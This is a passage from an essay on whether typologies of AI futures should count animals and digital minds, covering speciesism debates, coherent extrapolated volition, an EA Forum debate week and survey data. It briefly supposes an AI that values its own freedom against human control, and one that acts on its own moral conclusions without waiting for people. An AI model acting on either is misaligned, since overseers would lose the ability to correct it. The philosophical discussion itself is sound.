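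The essay ends with a story about benevolent aliens who have learned to run peaceful societies and propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity", appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams holds that people already rely on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human, but rarely spell it out because no other species on Earth can make the same appeal. The aliens might then conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", and that people who want to rise above every human prejudice might have no secure ground for disagreeing with the aliens.

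The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further support for it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must work, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. This defends Williams's description but doesn't answer Savulescu's main worry, because an attitude can be both deep and wrong. Williams recognized this danger and mentions the lies and violence that often come with group loyalty.

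The position allows more concern for animals than the essay's title suggests. Williams thinks people have reason to extend their sympathies to animals, and that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies. Grau, who finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing", adds that being human can matter morally, but that this leaves open when it matters and how much.

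Williams's argument is also awkward to use against digital minds. He says that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for a justification or offer one. Intelligent aliens could do both, so asking only how we should treat them would seriously underestimate the problem. The suffering digital servants in world 3 might well be able to argue their case. If so, they resemble the aliens more than the animals, and loyalty to humans would be only a starting position in a negotiation with them.

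### People who exist now

Another reason to care about human survival is that extinction would kill people alive today. On this view, we have duties to people who exist but no duty to create people who are merely possible. An AI catastrophe would therefore be terrible because of its billions of victims, and Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would not strengthen the case for preventing it.

This view supports giving human death a prominent place in a typology, but it fits the rest of the focus on humans poorly. Hens alive today also exist, so the view gives no reason to ignore them. It excludes future humans as well as digital minds that nobody has built yet. An author who counts only existing humans needs a further reason, such as loyalty to the species. The view also gives little basis for judging distant futures. Tegmark's scenarios cover millennia, and unless people learn to live that long,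 everyone who counts under this view would be dead for most of that time.

### Human authority over the human future

In Tegmark's Protector God scenario, people are happy and an AI secretly runs the world. Someone who cares only about human welfare might not object, but someone who thinks humans are entitled to run their own affairs would. The physicist Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the second kind of case in *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre argues that such a system would be a second species and would in time replace ours. "Perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not," Aguirre writes, but the future would belong to it.

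Aguirre instead proposes keeping AI as a tool, backed by hard limits on the computing power that developers can use. Under this proposal, humanity could still eventually choose to build more independent systems, "wise and powerful benefactors", once it knows how to do so safely, as long as humanity as a whole makes that choice and not a few companies or countries in a race. The value of a future therefore depends partly on who decides, and two futures with identical inhabitants could differ in value because people chose one and had the other forced on them.

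This is a good reason to include human control among a typology's sorting variables, as Globaia does. It doesn't settle whose interests the people in control should consider, since citizens with every right to elect their government can still elect one that mistreats foreigners.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has made the best-known human-first statements from a large AI company. In November 2025, when the division formed a superintelligence team, he wrote that "Humans matter more than AI". According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he wanted AI that is subservient to humans and keeps them "at the top of the food chain". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as advanced AI that always works in the service of people and humanity.

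Suleyman (2026) went further in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, asserting that AIs are not conscious, that they are "internally hollow", and that they must remain so if humanity is to flourish this century. The essay mainly criticizes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the behavior of its Claude models. In it, Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient and thinks the question is live enough to warrant caution. Suleyman argues that an AI trained on such a text would come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and might then be impossible to control.

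These statements combine a factual claim, that AIs feel nothing, with a moral claim, that humans matter more. If the factual claim is true, the moral claim is hardly controversial, because few people think an unfeeling tool matters for its own sake. Human priority becomes a substantial moral position only if an AI could have interests of its own. And if nobody should ever build a conscious AI, a typology ought to show which futures contain one. Merging worlds 3 and 5 would hide whether a future contains the conscious AI that Suleyman warns against.

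### Arguments against human priority

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) argues that the principle behind movements for human equality also applies to animals. People differ in intelligence, strength and character, so equality can't depend on everyone having the same abilities. It has to be a moral principle that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them. A being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy things, and many animals can. Giving less weight to a pig's pain because the pig isn't human is therefore the same kind of bias as giving less weight to a person's pain because of race. Equal weight doesn't require equal treatment, since people have some interests that pigs don't, such as voting.

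Singer took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder. *Science and Speciesism* traces Singer's use of it to two utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham held that each should count for one and none for more than one, and Sidgwick wrote that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Williams says this point of view doesn't exist, but Singer's argument doesn't need it. Savulescu replies to Williams that critics of human priority need only appeal to things that humans already value or disvalue, such as the badness of suffering. Someone who hates suffering can ask why that concern should be limited to humans.

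People have since made the charge of speciesism in arguments about AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* recounts that Larry Page called a critic speciesist for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. The essay also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if we can create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer human extinction to free the planet's resources for those beings. This is close to the conclusion that Williams feared, but opposing speciesism doesn't require it. Giving equal weight to everyone's interests means counting those of living humans, most of whom want to go on living, and a being that doesn't exist yet has no interests to neglect.

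A weaker premise than Singer's is enough to include animals in a description of the future. *Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) starts from the claim that sentience is sufficient for moral consideration and applies it to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. Some writers define longtermism as concern for humanity and its descendants, but the view itself doesn't require that limit. A longtermist might prioritize human cultures, biodiversity, happiness or the reduction of suffering.

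Horta and Rozas reject the idea that animals' interests count for less than equally strong human interests, but they point out that even someone who accepts it has to consider how animals will fare. To ignore animals entirely, an author must hold that their interests count for nothing, or that nothing in the long-term future could make their lives better or worse. Horta and Rozas cite estimates that people kill more than eighty billion land vertebrates and around two trillion aquatic ones every year. If a land vertebrate counted for a thousandth of a person, the land vertebrates alone would count as much as eighty million people a year. These numbers could grow much larger in World 4, because farming of insects and other invertebrates is already expanding and synthetic biology might allow people to design new animals for human use.

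Richard Routley's "last man" thought experiment suggests that sentient beings may not be the only things that count. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), Routley imagined the only survivor of a worldwide collapse, who sets about destroying every living thing within reach, animal or plant, painlessly if need be. An ethic that forbids only harm to other people would permit this, since there are none left to harm, but Routley expected readers to think it wrong anyway. Plants presumably feel nothing, so if destroying the last forest is wrong, the reason must be something other than suffering. A critic could reply that the story shows only that the man has a bad character, not that the forest has value. If Routley is right, though, the five test worlds have a gap too, because world 1 contains nothing conscious but could be either bare rock or covered in forest.

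All these arguments were available to people writing about AI, but few seem to have taken them up, judging by Owe and Baum's counts. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Owe and Baum took the sets of ethics principles from a survey by Jobin and colleagues and the AI projects from a survey by Baum, so they didn't select them to make this point. They praise one program, Microsoft's AI for Earth, for giving nonhumans explicit moral consideration through its support for wildlife and biodiversity projects. Putting humans ahead of AI, as Suleyman does at Microsoft, doesn't require putting them ahead of everything else, and the company has also supported work that values animals for their own sake.

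### A method that starts with living humans

Assumptions about who counts matter most when someone builds them into a procedure. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky set out in 2004 in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is a proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its designers are confident they can get it to pursue a complicated goal. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that the AI would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better.

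For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. The AI would similarly use a model of every living person's mind to work out what each would want if they knew what it knows, and would act only where those wishes agree. It would prevent people from being turned into paper clips, since nearly everyone would presumably still want that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would probably still disagree about them.

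Designers have to choose the extrapolation base, the people whose wishes the AI models, before the AI can work anything out. Arbital gives three reasons for choosing living humans rather than all mammals. First, if humans ought to care about mammals, reflection will lead them to do so and the AI will act accordingly, whereas including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Third, some people may not care about animals, and a fair compromise among humans would let those who do care use their share of influence to protect animals.

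The compromise might protect animals well, because few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with superintelligence, and even a small group that strongly objected could stop it. But bargaining rules that favor minorities with strong preferences can also give power to cruel groups. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that under one such rule, 1 percent of the population could take over the whole future by threatening to create something like hell.

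Yudkowsky also saw that the first two replies could justify extrapolating only the AI's builders. The builders could say that they might be wrong to include everyone else, that reflection would correct the error if they were, and that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain some horror. His case therefore depends mostly on the third reply, and on the political fact that mammals aren't sponsoring the project and can't withdraw their support. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an obvious place for people to settle without negotiating. This argument concerns how humans can avoid fighting over AI, and it doesn't settle whether mammals deserve a say. Even the political argument is open to doubt. A commenter on the page noted that a rich person might want weight to follow present influence, while a parent of many children might want to count future generations, and that neither has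 an obvious reason to yield.

### Adding every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues for widening the base, the group whose values the AI extrapolates, beyond humans. Moret asks readers to imagine a base that includes only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only men. After enough reflection, the executive might give everyone else's interests equal weight, but nobody else would want to rely on that, because they would be the ones harmed if it turned out to be false. Animals and digital minds are in the same position when the base includes only humans.

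Moret thinks nonhumans would be in a worse position if only humans' values were extrapolated than other people would be if only men's were. People tend to care less about beings that are less like them, and factory farming shows how far that can go. Extrapolating only men's values would be even more alarming if men had treated everyone else as humans treat farmed animals. Digital minds would also be especially easy to harm in enormous numbers, since copying them and keeping them in misery might take little effort, whereas human victims would try to rebel or escape. The suffering of digital minds might also go unnoticed.

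The proposed alternative, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, present and future. Moret adds that the AI should consider the beings that exist at each moment, including new ones as they come into existence. If it instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with simple wishes and satisfy those. Under Moret's rule, the wishes of any new population of suffering minds would count immediately, and those minds would presumably want the suffering to stop.

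The reply that reflective humans would extend their concern anyway is a prediction, and it may be true. Arbital describes what might happen if it were false in what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem, where 90 percent of people, even after ideal reflection, want a world in which they have rights but may own and hurt artificial people. That is world 3, and the original procedure would have produced it while working as intended. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. The AI would then try again, leaving out any parts of people's extrapolated minds that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes vetoed that result too, the AI would shut down. The artificial people still get no vote, and their safety depends on the goodwill of a smaller group of humans.

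Moret has the stronger moral argument. Yudkowsky includes young children and people who have never heard of AI partly because they will be present in the future and because ignoring powerless people would make the designers jerks. Many animals will be present too, and they are no less powerless. The practical question is much harder. Insects vastly outnumber people, so an AI that gave every sentient individual an equal say might disregard humans almost entirely, and Moret's definition doesn't specify how much weight each being should get. Moret also concedes that an AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them and fail to detect their suffering, and that people who oppose the plan might react in ways that leave nonhumans worse off. Moret therefore claims only that there are very strong reasons for including nonhumans, and that other reasons might outweigh them.

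### How each position ranks the test worlds

None of these writers has ranked the five worlds, so the rankings in the table are inferred from their arguments, on the assumption that humans fare equally well and remain in charge in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

| Position | Likely ranking | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans count | 3, 4 and 5 tie, with 1 and 2 tied below them | Nothing about other beings |
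| Loyalty with concern for others (Williams) | 5, then 3 and 4, then 2, then 1 | Suffering so great that loyalty no longer excuses it |
| People alive now come first | 3, 4 and 5 above 1 and 2, if today's people are the ones affected | When and how humans died out, and whether living animals count |
| Human authority (Aguirre) | 3, 4 and 5 above 1 and 2 | Whether humanity as a whole freely chose world 2 |
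| Humans first, with no conscious AI (Suleyman) | 5 or 4 at the top, provided that neither contains conscious AI | Whether animals count, which the statements about AI don't settle |
| Equal weight for similar interests (Singer) | 5 above 3 and 4, and 2 above 1 | The amount of suffering, which could put 3 or 4 below 1 |
| Value in nature itself (Routley) | 5 probably first | Whether ecosystems survive in each world |

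The largest disagreement is over world 2, where conscious AIs live well after humans are gone. Someone loyal to the human species would see it as a defeat with some consolation. Someone who gives equal weight to similar interests might rank it above world 3, and even above world 5 if the AI civilization is large enough. Horta and Rozas start from the premise that sentience is sufficient for a life to count. This premise doesn't determine a complete ranking, but it does rule out the first row's indifference between worlds 3, 4 and 5.

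Partiality toward humans can therefore justify ranking worlds 3, 4 and 5 above world 2, and a typology that first divides outcomes by whether humans survive expresses that preference accurately. But partiality is a view about how much different beings count, and applying it requires knowing which beings are there and how they are doing. A parent who runs past other children to save their own from a fire would still acknowledge that the others were there. Williams, who defends loyalty to the species, would need to know about the animals in world 4 to be humane toward them, and about the digital minds in world 3 to know whether they had a case to make. An author who leaves such beings out of the description needs a further reason, such as that their fate has no bearing on the question being asked, or the much stronger belief that they do not count at all.

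## Whether a good outcome for humans is good for other beings

One such reason would be that readers could infer how animals and digital minds were faring from how humans were faring. A typology that tracked only humans would then lose little, even for an author who cares a great deal about animals. The convergence assumption is the belief that outcomes good for humans will by default be good for other sentient beings. It is a factual claim, so people with quite different moral views can accept or reject it.

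This defense works only if outcomes for other beings, good or bad, vary little within each category of human fate. If animals fared terribly in every future where people thrive, a single note beside that category would cover them. But if animals did well in 70 percent of those futures, the category would contain two very different kinds of world, even though the convergence assumption would be right more often than not. The condition also applies to futures that are bad for humans, which the assumption doesn't cover. For example, humans are extinct in worlds 1 and 2, but only world 2 contains conscious AIs living well.

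Humans thrive in worlds 3, 4 and 5, but digital servants suffer in world 3 and animal farming expands in world 4. These invented worlds show only that the condition could fail. How likely it is to fail depends on how thriving humans would treat other beings.

### Norton's convergence hypothesis

Environmental philosophers debated a similar claim long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), Bryan Norton proposed the convergence hypothesis. Norton thought that environmentalists who value nature only for what it does for people would end up supporting much the same policies as those who value it for its own sake, as long as the first group considered the full range of human values and looked far enough ahead. Someone who wants clean water, new medicines and beautiful landscapes for distant descendants has to protect ecosystems, and therefore most of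 the species in them. If Norton is right, environmentalists can work together on conservation without agreeing on whether nature has intrinsic value.

The main objection is that the overlap is incomplete. The philosopher Brian Steverson argued in 1995 that some species could disappear without damaging anything people depend on, so a human-centered policy would give no reason to save them. A defender of Norton can answer that nobody knows in advance which species are dispensable, so it is safer to keep nearly all of them. But this answer gets weaker as people learn more about ecosystems or find substitutes for what ecosystems provide.

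Norton's hypothesis also concerns policies toward species and ecosystems, not the welfare of individual animals. People need pollinators, but they don't need hens to have room to turn around, and crowding hens makes eggs cheaper. The AI version of the assumption therefore needs a different argument. Norton's hypothesis is that humans protect nature because they rely on it, but humans with very capable machines might hardly rely on other living things. The argument would then have to rest on the hope that humans would be rich or wise enough to treat other beings kindly.

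### The debate of March 2026

The EA Forum spent the week of March 23–29, 2026, debating whether this hope is justified. Toby Tremlett, who organized the event, began by asking readers to help word the topic in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026). The post started from Kevin Xia's suggestion that a future in which people benefit from AI would, by default, be good for "other sentient beings" too. Xia wanted to know whether ordinary AI safety work already helps animals enough, or whether animals need separate work. Tremlett found nearly every phrase ambiguous. For example, "goes well for humans" might mean that humans stay in control, or only that they don't go extinct.

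Four days later, *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) revised the statement. It replaced "AI" with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "other sentient beings" with "animals", which took digital minds out of the main question. The new version also said that things would "probably" go well for animals, and defined "probably" as a 70 percent chance. A reader objected that a sliding scale made no sense for a threshold, since anyone who put the chance at 60 percent should vote no. Tremlett dropped the word, and the final statement was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." On the last day, Michael Dickens, who wrote several posts for the event, still thought the poll was about a 70 percent threshold, and asked whether an estimate of about 70 percent meant voting in the exact middle.

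Any logged-in user could vote by placing an icon on a slider, and EA Forum published the result as an image. Steven Rouk, commenting in the week's discussion thread, which Tremlett (2026) had opened with *AGI & Animals*, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree". The voters selected themselves and came from a movement in which worry about AI and concern for animals are both unusually common, so the result can't be taken as public or expert opinion. It does show that people who had thought about both subjects, and mostly wanted the statement to be true, did not agree that it was.

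Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Tremlett deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined, and several participants read them in ways that made the statement true almost by definition. Lee Wall, one of the invited speakers, held that if AGI fixed today's values in place or concentrated power in a few hands, it had not gone well for humans. That reading rules out many of the futures that are worst for animals, but it applies to a typology only if the categories define a good outcome the same way. A future counts as Aaronson and Barak's Futurama if people are healthier, richer and better educated, whether or not they have become wiser.

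Peter Wildeford distinguished two more readings in Tremlett's thread. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. On the evidential reading, we know only that AGI went well for humans, and we infer what we can about animals from that. Wildeford was more hopeful about the evidential reading, because a world where AGI has gone well for people has probably had enormous economic growth, which might leave factory farming behind. The evidential reading is also the one that matters for a typology, since the categories are based on how humans fared, not on how they got there.

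### Abundance and the future of meat

The best argument for convergence starts from the fact that hardly anyone wants farmed animals to suffer. Their suffering is a by-product of producing meat, milk and eggs cheaply. A participant called OscarD argued that when intelligence costs almost nothing, the tradeoffs that now constrain people disappear, and their ultimate values determine more of what happens. More people value animals' welfare than value their suffering. If so, even a weak preference for treating animals well would prevail once doing so cost almost nothing.

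Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at the research group Rethink Priorities, listed five ways this might happen during a live discussion, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026):

- People who feel secure may extend their moral concern to more beings.
- Wealth may provide more money for animal welfare, which now gets very little compared with the size of the meat industry.
- Technology developed for human purposes may make animal farming obsolete.
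- Better institutions may extend their benefits to animals.
- A sufficiently capable AI may reason its own way to taking animal suffering seriously, and act on that without waiting for people to change their minds.

McKay did not claim that any of these was likely. Several depend on each other less than one might expect, so one could fail without defeating the case for convergence. But McKay also pointed out that wealthy societies industrialized animal farming while their citizens reported more concern for animals.

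The most common objection from voters was factory farming. Economic growth and better technology gave people cheaper food and longer lives, but also led them to crowd animals into sheds in numbers that no earlier society could have managed. Adam Kruger wrote in Tremlett's thread about first voting "slightly agree", expecting AGI to speed up the development of meat substitutes, then moving to slight disagreement after thinking about the last couple of centuries. This history is strong evidence against convergence as a general rule, because people did much better while the animals in their power did much worse. It is weaker evidence about the future. Erich Grunewald compared it with the industrial revolution, which may have left many people worse off before it left most of them better off, and expected a similar turning point for animals once substitutes have more room to improve than meat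 does.

Much then depends on cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* is a reply to the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who guessed that advanced AI had an 80 percent chance of making cultivated meat possible, and that cultivated meat would then have a 70 percent chance of displacing factory farms, for a combined chance of 56 percent. The reply accepts the first number but lowers the second to 40 percent, which reduces the combined chance to 32 percent.

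The reason for the cut is that robots and better biology would make farmed meat cheaper too. Animals waste feed on growing bones and moving around, which should give cultivated meat an advantage, but the waste varies by species. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, so cultivated shrimp might never be cheaper than farmed shrimp. In a very rich society, the price difference would hardly matter. Someone choosing between a year of farmed meat for $10 and a year of cultivated meat for $10.25 would pick whichever they liked better, and the essay cites a figure that only 13 percent of today's consumers would prefer cultivated meat.

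The essay presents these percentages as guesses, but its reasoning about prices is sound and weakens the argument from abundance. Wealth makes both kind and cruel treatment of animals more affordable. A June 2026 Rethink Priorities report on AI and cultivated meat reached a compatible conclusion that if AI tools fulfill their potential in the laboratory, institutions and consumers will become the binding constraint. The essay on factory farms allows for a different route to a good outcome. Farmers crowd animals because space and care cost money, and a rich enough society could require much better conditions at a cost no one would notice. But people would have to pass and enforce such rules, and they already decline many improvements that would cost them very little.

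A comment under the essay suggests why some people in AI safety consider this dispute irrelevant. The commenter wrote that most colleagues outside the campaign for a pause in AI development are resigned to biological humans mostly disappearing once AI transforms the world, even in the best scenarios. Others thought a few would remain, living somewhat as the Amish do today. If most people have become software, few of them will eat animals. Advocates for animals tended instead to picture a future of richer people with familiar appetites. Both futures could be described as going well for humans, but a typology that puts them in the same category doesn't distinguish a future with animal farming from one without it.

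### Wild animals and the case for assuming nothing

Cheaper substitutes for meat would not help wild animals, who greatly outnumber farmed ones. Their lives involve much hunger, disease and predation, and people disagree about whether the good in them outweighs the bad. AGI could help if people wanted it to. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering imagined humans telling it to stop baby gazelles from being eaten alive while keeping nature beautiful and ecosystems complex. But many people think that nature is good as it is and that humans should leave it alone.

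People who love nature might also terraform other planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, which could multiply whatever suffering there is in the wild. A participant called Jo, who works in animal welfare, thought this was at least ten times as likely under an AGI that is friendly to humans as under one that has escaped their control. For Jo, a small chance of such a large harm outweighed a good outcome in most other scenarios.

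Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance that AGI goes well for animals, given that it goes well for humans, at about 30 percent. In this estimate, humans do well if they are at least as well off as they are now, while animals do well only if their balance of good and bad experiences improves meaningfully and the good outweighs the bad. Applying the human standard to both would avoid any apparent unfairness, but slightly larger cages would then count as a good outcome for a caged hen, because its present life is so poor. Aidan Kankyoku put the chance at about 70 percent and still thought efforts aimed specifically at animals were necessary.

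The gap between 30 and 70 percent matters less for a typology than it seems. Both estimates imply that many futures in which humans thrive are good for animals and many are not, so knowing how humans fare is not enough to determine how animals fare.

Jim Buhler went further and argued that we should make no assumption in either direction. Buhler voted 0 percent, but explained in Tremlett's thread that the vote expressed confidence that we shouldn't believe things would go well for animals, not a belief that they would go badly. Buhler compares a future in which humans stay in charge with one in which AI disempowers or kills them. Animal farming depends on human power, so it would last longer if humans stayed in charge, even if they eventually banned it. The human-led future would be better for animals overall only if wild animals gained more from it than farmed animals lost.

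Wild animals might gain if people deliberately improved their lives on a vast scale, or if cities and mines happened to shrink populations whose lives are mostly bad. The first would require motives that few people have today and interventions that don't backfire. Calling the second a gain requires knowing that those lives are not worth living. Buhler thinks that anyone weighing such considerations has to rely on opaque judgment calls, and sees little reason to expect these to do better than chance. *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, the Forum's selection of five of the event's 18 posts, described Buhler's contribution as a practiced example of equipollence, the skeptic's skill of balancing arguments so that neither side wins.

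"No better than chance" seems too strong for farmed animals, since there is a long record of prices, diets and laws to reason from. It is much easier to accept for wild animals on planets that nobody has reached. Buhler is mainly concerned with how to choose between causes, which is why the comparison with an AI takeover matters. Someone building a typology doesn't need that comparison or all of Buhler's doubt. If the fate of animals can't be inferred from the fate of humans, a typology can include it only by recording it separately.

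### Animals in the training of AI systems

Several of the hopeful arguments rely on AI to give people wise advice or to act wisely itself. Whether it does so depends on what developers train it to value. *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) observes that most talk about AI risk concerns systems that pursue goals humans don't share, then asks readers to imagine what could happen if AI did what humans want.

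Developers first train a language model on text that people have written, then adjust it, often by rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly. Animals do neither the writing nor the rating, so they can affect the result only through what people think of them. Eckerström Liedholm therefore describes some indifference to animals as built into current alignment work rather than an accidental flaw. If success means capturing the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming, a successfully aligned AI would permit it too. The worst case is value lock-in, in which the systems that run the world preserve one generation's values so that later moral progress can't change them.

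Yip Fai Tse and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment proposals largely disregard animals, and that developers have strong reasons to give AI at least a basic concern for them where the cost is not significant. Eckerström Liedholm reports that Tse and collaborators, in work published in 2022 and 2025, reviewed about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI and found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare. The 2022 work also covered about 70 university courses on the ethics of AI or computer science, none of which discussed AI's impact on animals, though one dealt with wildlife preservation. These counts resemble Owe and Baum's and have the same limitation, since what people chose to put in a guideline is only indirect evidence of how a trained model will behave.

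Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small open models from Meta and Google to rate how much of a mind various things have, on a scale from 0 to 10, and put the same questions to 500 people. People gave nonhuman animals an average of 6.25, and the models gave them 4.04. For chatbots and other technology, the models' ratings were close to the human ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the low score for animals to safety training, which discourages models from claiming minds of their own and seems to make them more reluctant to see minds elsewhere. Nobody appears to have intended this effect on how models rate animals. These models are far behind the best current systems, and a model can underrate animals' minds and still recommend treating them well. But the finding is evidence against the idea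 that a model trained on human attitudes will be at least as considerate as humans are, since training pushed these models' ratings of animals' minds below the human average.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude now mentions animal welfare, a change made after the reviews by Tse and collaborators. The forum essay *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that many people in AI safety have done significant work on animal welfare, and that the field has thought harder about animals' long-term future than animal advocates have. If that is right, the people closest to the technology may care more about animals than the public does. Their concern will matter only if it affects what they train the models to do, and a company that trains its models to follow users' wishes would leave the treatment of animals up to the public.

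Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, recalls expecting a decade ago that alignment would look something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Dickens was fairly confident that human values, extrapolated this way, would include concern for all sentient beings. Developers have since built their systems by other means, and Dickens no longer knows what to think.

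### Digital minds as workers

The argument from abundance is weaker for digital minds than for farmed animals. Hens are an inefficient way to make food, so a richer and cleverer society may no longer need them. But a digital mind that writes software or runs a factory helps produce the abundance, and the better it works, the more copies people will want. If such minds suffer, their suffering could grow with human prosperity, as factory farming did.

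Unconscious AI could replace conscious digital workers, much as cultivated meat might replace farmed hens. Nobody knows whether a system can do the same work without feeling anything. If it can, developers could build only systems of that kind, and people would enjoy the benefits without harming anyone. If consciousness comes with the abilities that make a worker useful, there is no such substitute, and the remaining hope would be Tegmark's idea of an AI that enjoys its work. Designers have far more control over a digital mind than a farmer has over a hen, and they might give up little or nothing by making it content. In that respect, human interests are easier to reconcile with those of digital minds than with those of animals, provided that somebody makes the effort and can tell whether it has worked.

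An animal in pain can at least struggle or cry out. It would be harder to tell whether an AI system was suffering, partly because of how developers train these systems. Kim and colleagues describe a central aim of alignment for AI companions and tutors as preventing models from attributing consciousness or emotions to themselves. There is good reason for this, since some users form delusional beliefs about chatbots. But a model trained this way would deny having feelings whether or not it had any, so people could thrive alongside suffering digital workers and sincerely believe that the machines felt nothing.

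Animals and AIs also differ in whether human success requires power over them. People could flourish without power over any animal, but many writers, including Aguirre, think people can flourish in the long run only if they keep control of AI. Tremlett's notes for voters list humans remaining in control of AI tools as one example of things going well. If an AI had an interest in its own freedom, that interest would conflict by definition with a human outcome that includes control of AI, and no amount of wealth would remove the conflict.

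Some suffering could also come from products that people want out of affection. A commenter named alene imagined owners asking for a digital copy of a dying dog. To perfect the product, an AI runs tests on 100,000 copies of dogs' brains. Mistakes in early versions make some of the copies suffer badly, and they have no bodies to show it with. The owners love their dogs and would be sorry to hear about the tests, but never see them.

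Two days after publishing the 30 percent estimate, Eckerström Liedholm added a note that almost all experience after AGI might belong to simulated minds that are neither human nor animal, in which case the fate of animals might not determine how things went for morally relevant beings in general. The first wording of the debate, which referred to "other sentient beings", would have covered those minds, but the statement people voted on did not.

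## What audiences care about

An author who believes that animals and digital minds matter, and doubts that human success will help them, may still sort futures by what happens to humans because of the readers. Someone who wants to warn people about AI or win support for a policy has an incentive to choose categories that those people already care about. "Everyone dies" needs less explanation than "the successors turn out not to be conscious". If this is why typologies center on humans, they depend on an assumption about what audiences care about, which surveys can test.

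### Authors and officials who name their audience

The clearest evidence comes from politics. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. None of the four mentions extinction, animals or any interests that AI systems might have.

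According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister told a committee of MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and did not want to alarm anybody. He wanted people to approach AI with a view to "the maximum benefit for humankind". A year earlier, LabourList, a news site for Labour Party supporters, published the op-ed *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which named its audience in its title and described the dangers of smarter-than-human AI as risks for British citizens.

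Campaigners also study which arguments people accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) asked Americans which benefits were good reasons to develop expert-level or superhuman AI and which risks were good reasons not to. Half of the respondents thought advanced AI was very likely to do significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. A group that runs such a poll learns which arguments will persuade people, but the poll doesn't prove that the group chose its arguments because they were persuasive.

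None of these documents is a typology, and an MP who speaks only of citizens may just be describing the job. People who write typologies have no constituents, and few of them say that they chose their categories to suit their readers. Critch and Tsimerman come closest, since they wrote for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. For the rest, persuasion is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence for it, so it helps to consider what a typology written to suit its audience would look like.

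### People and zebras

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78 percent of 183 Americans said so, and that they felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale). The harder question, which the researchers took from Parfit, is whether people think extinction is uniquely bad, meaning far worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors.

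Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. The study used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Anyone who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

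The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | What participants read | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
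| Animals | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | A catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
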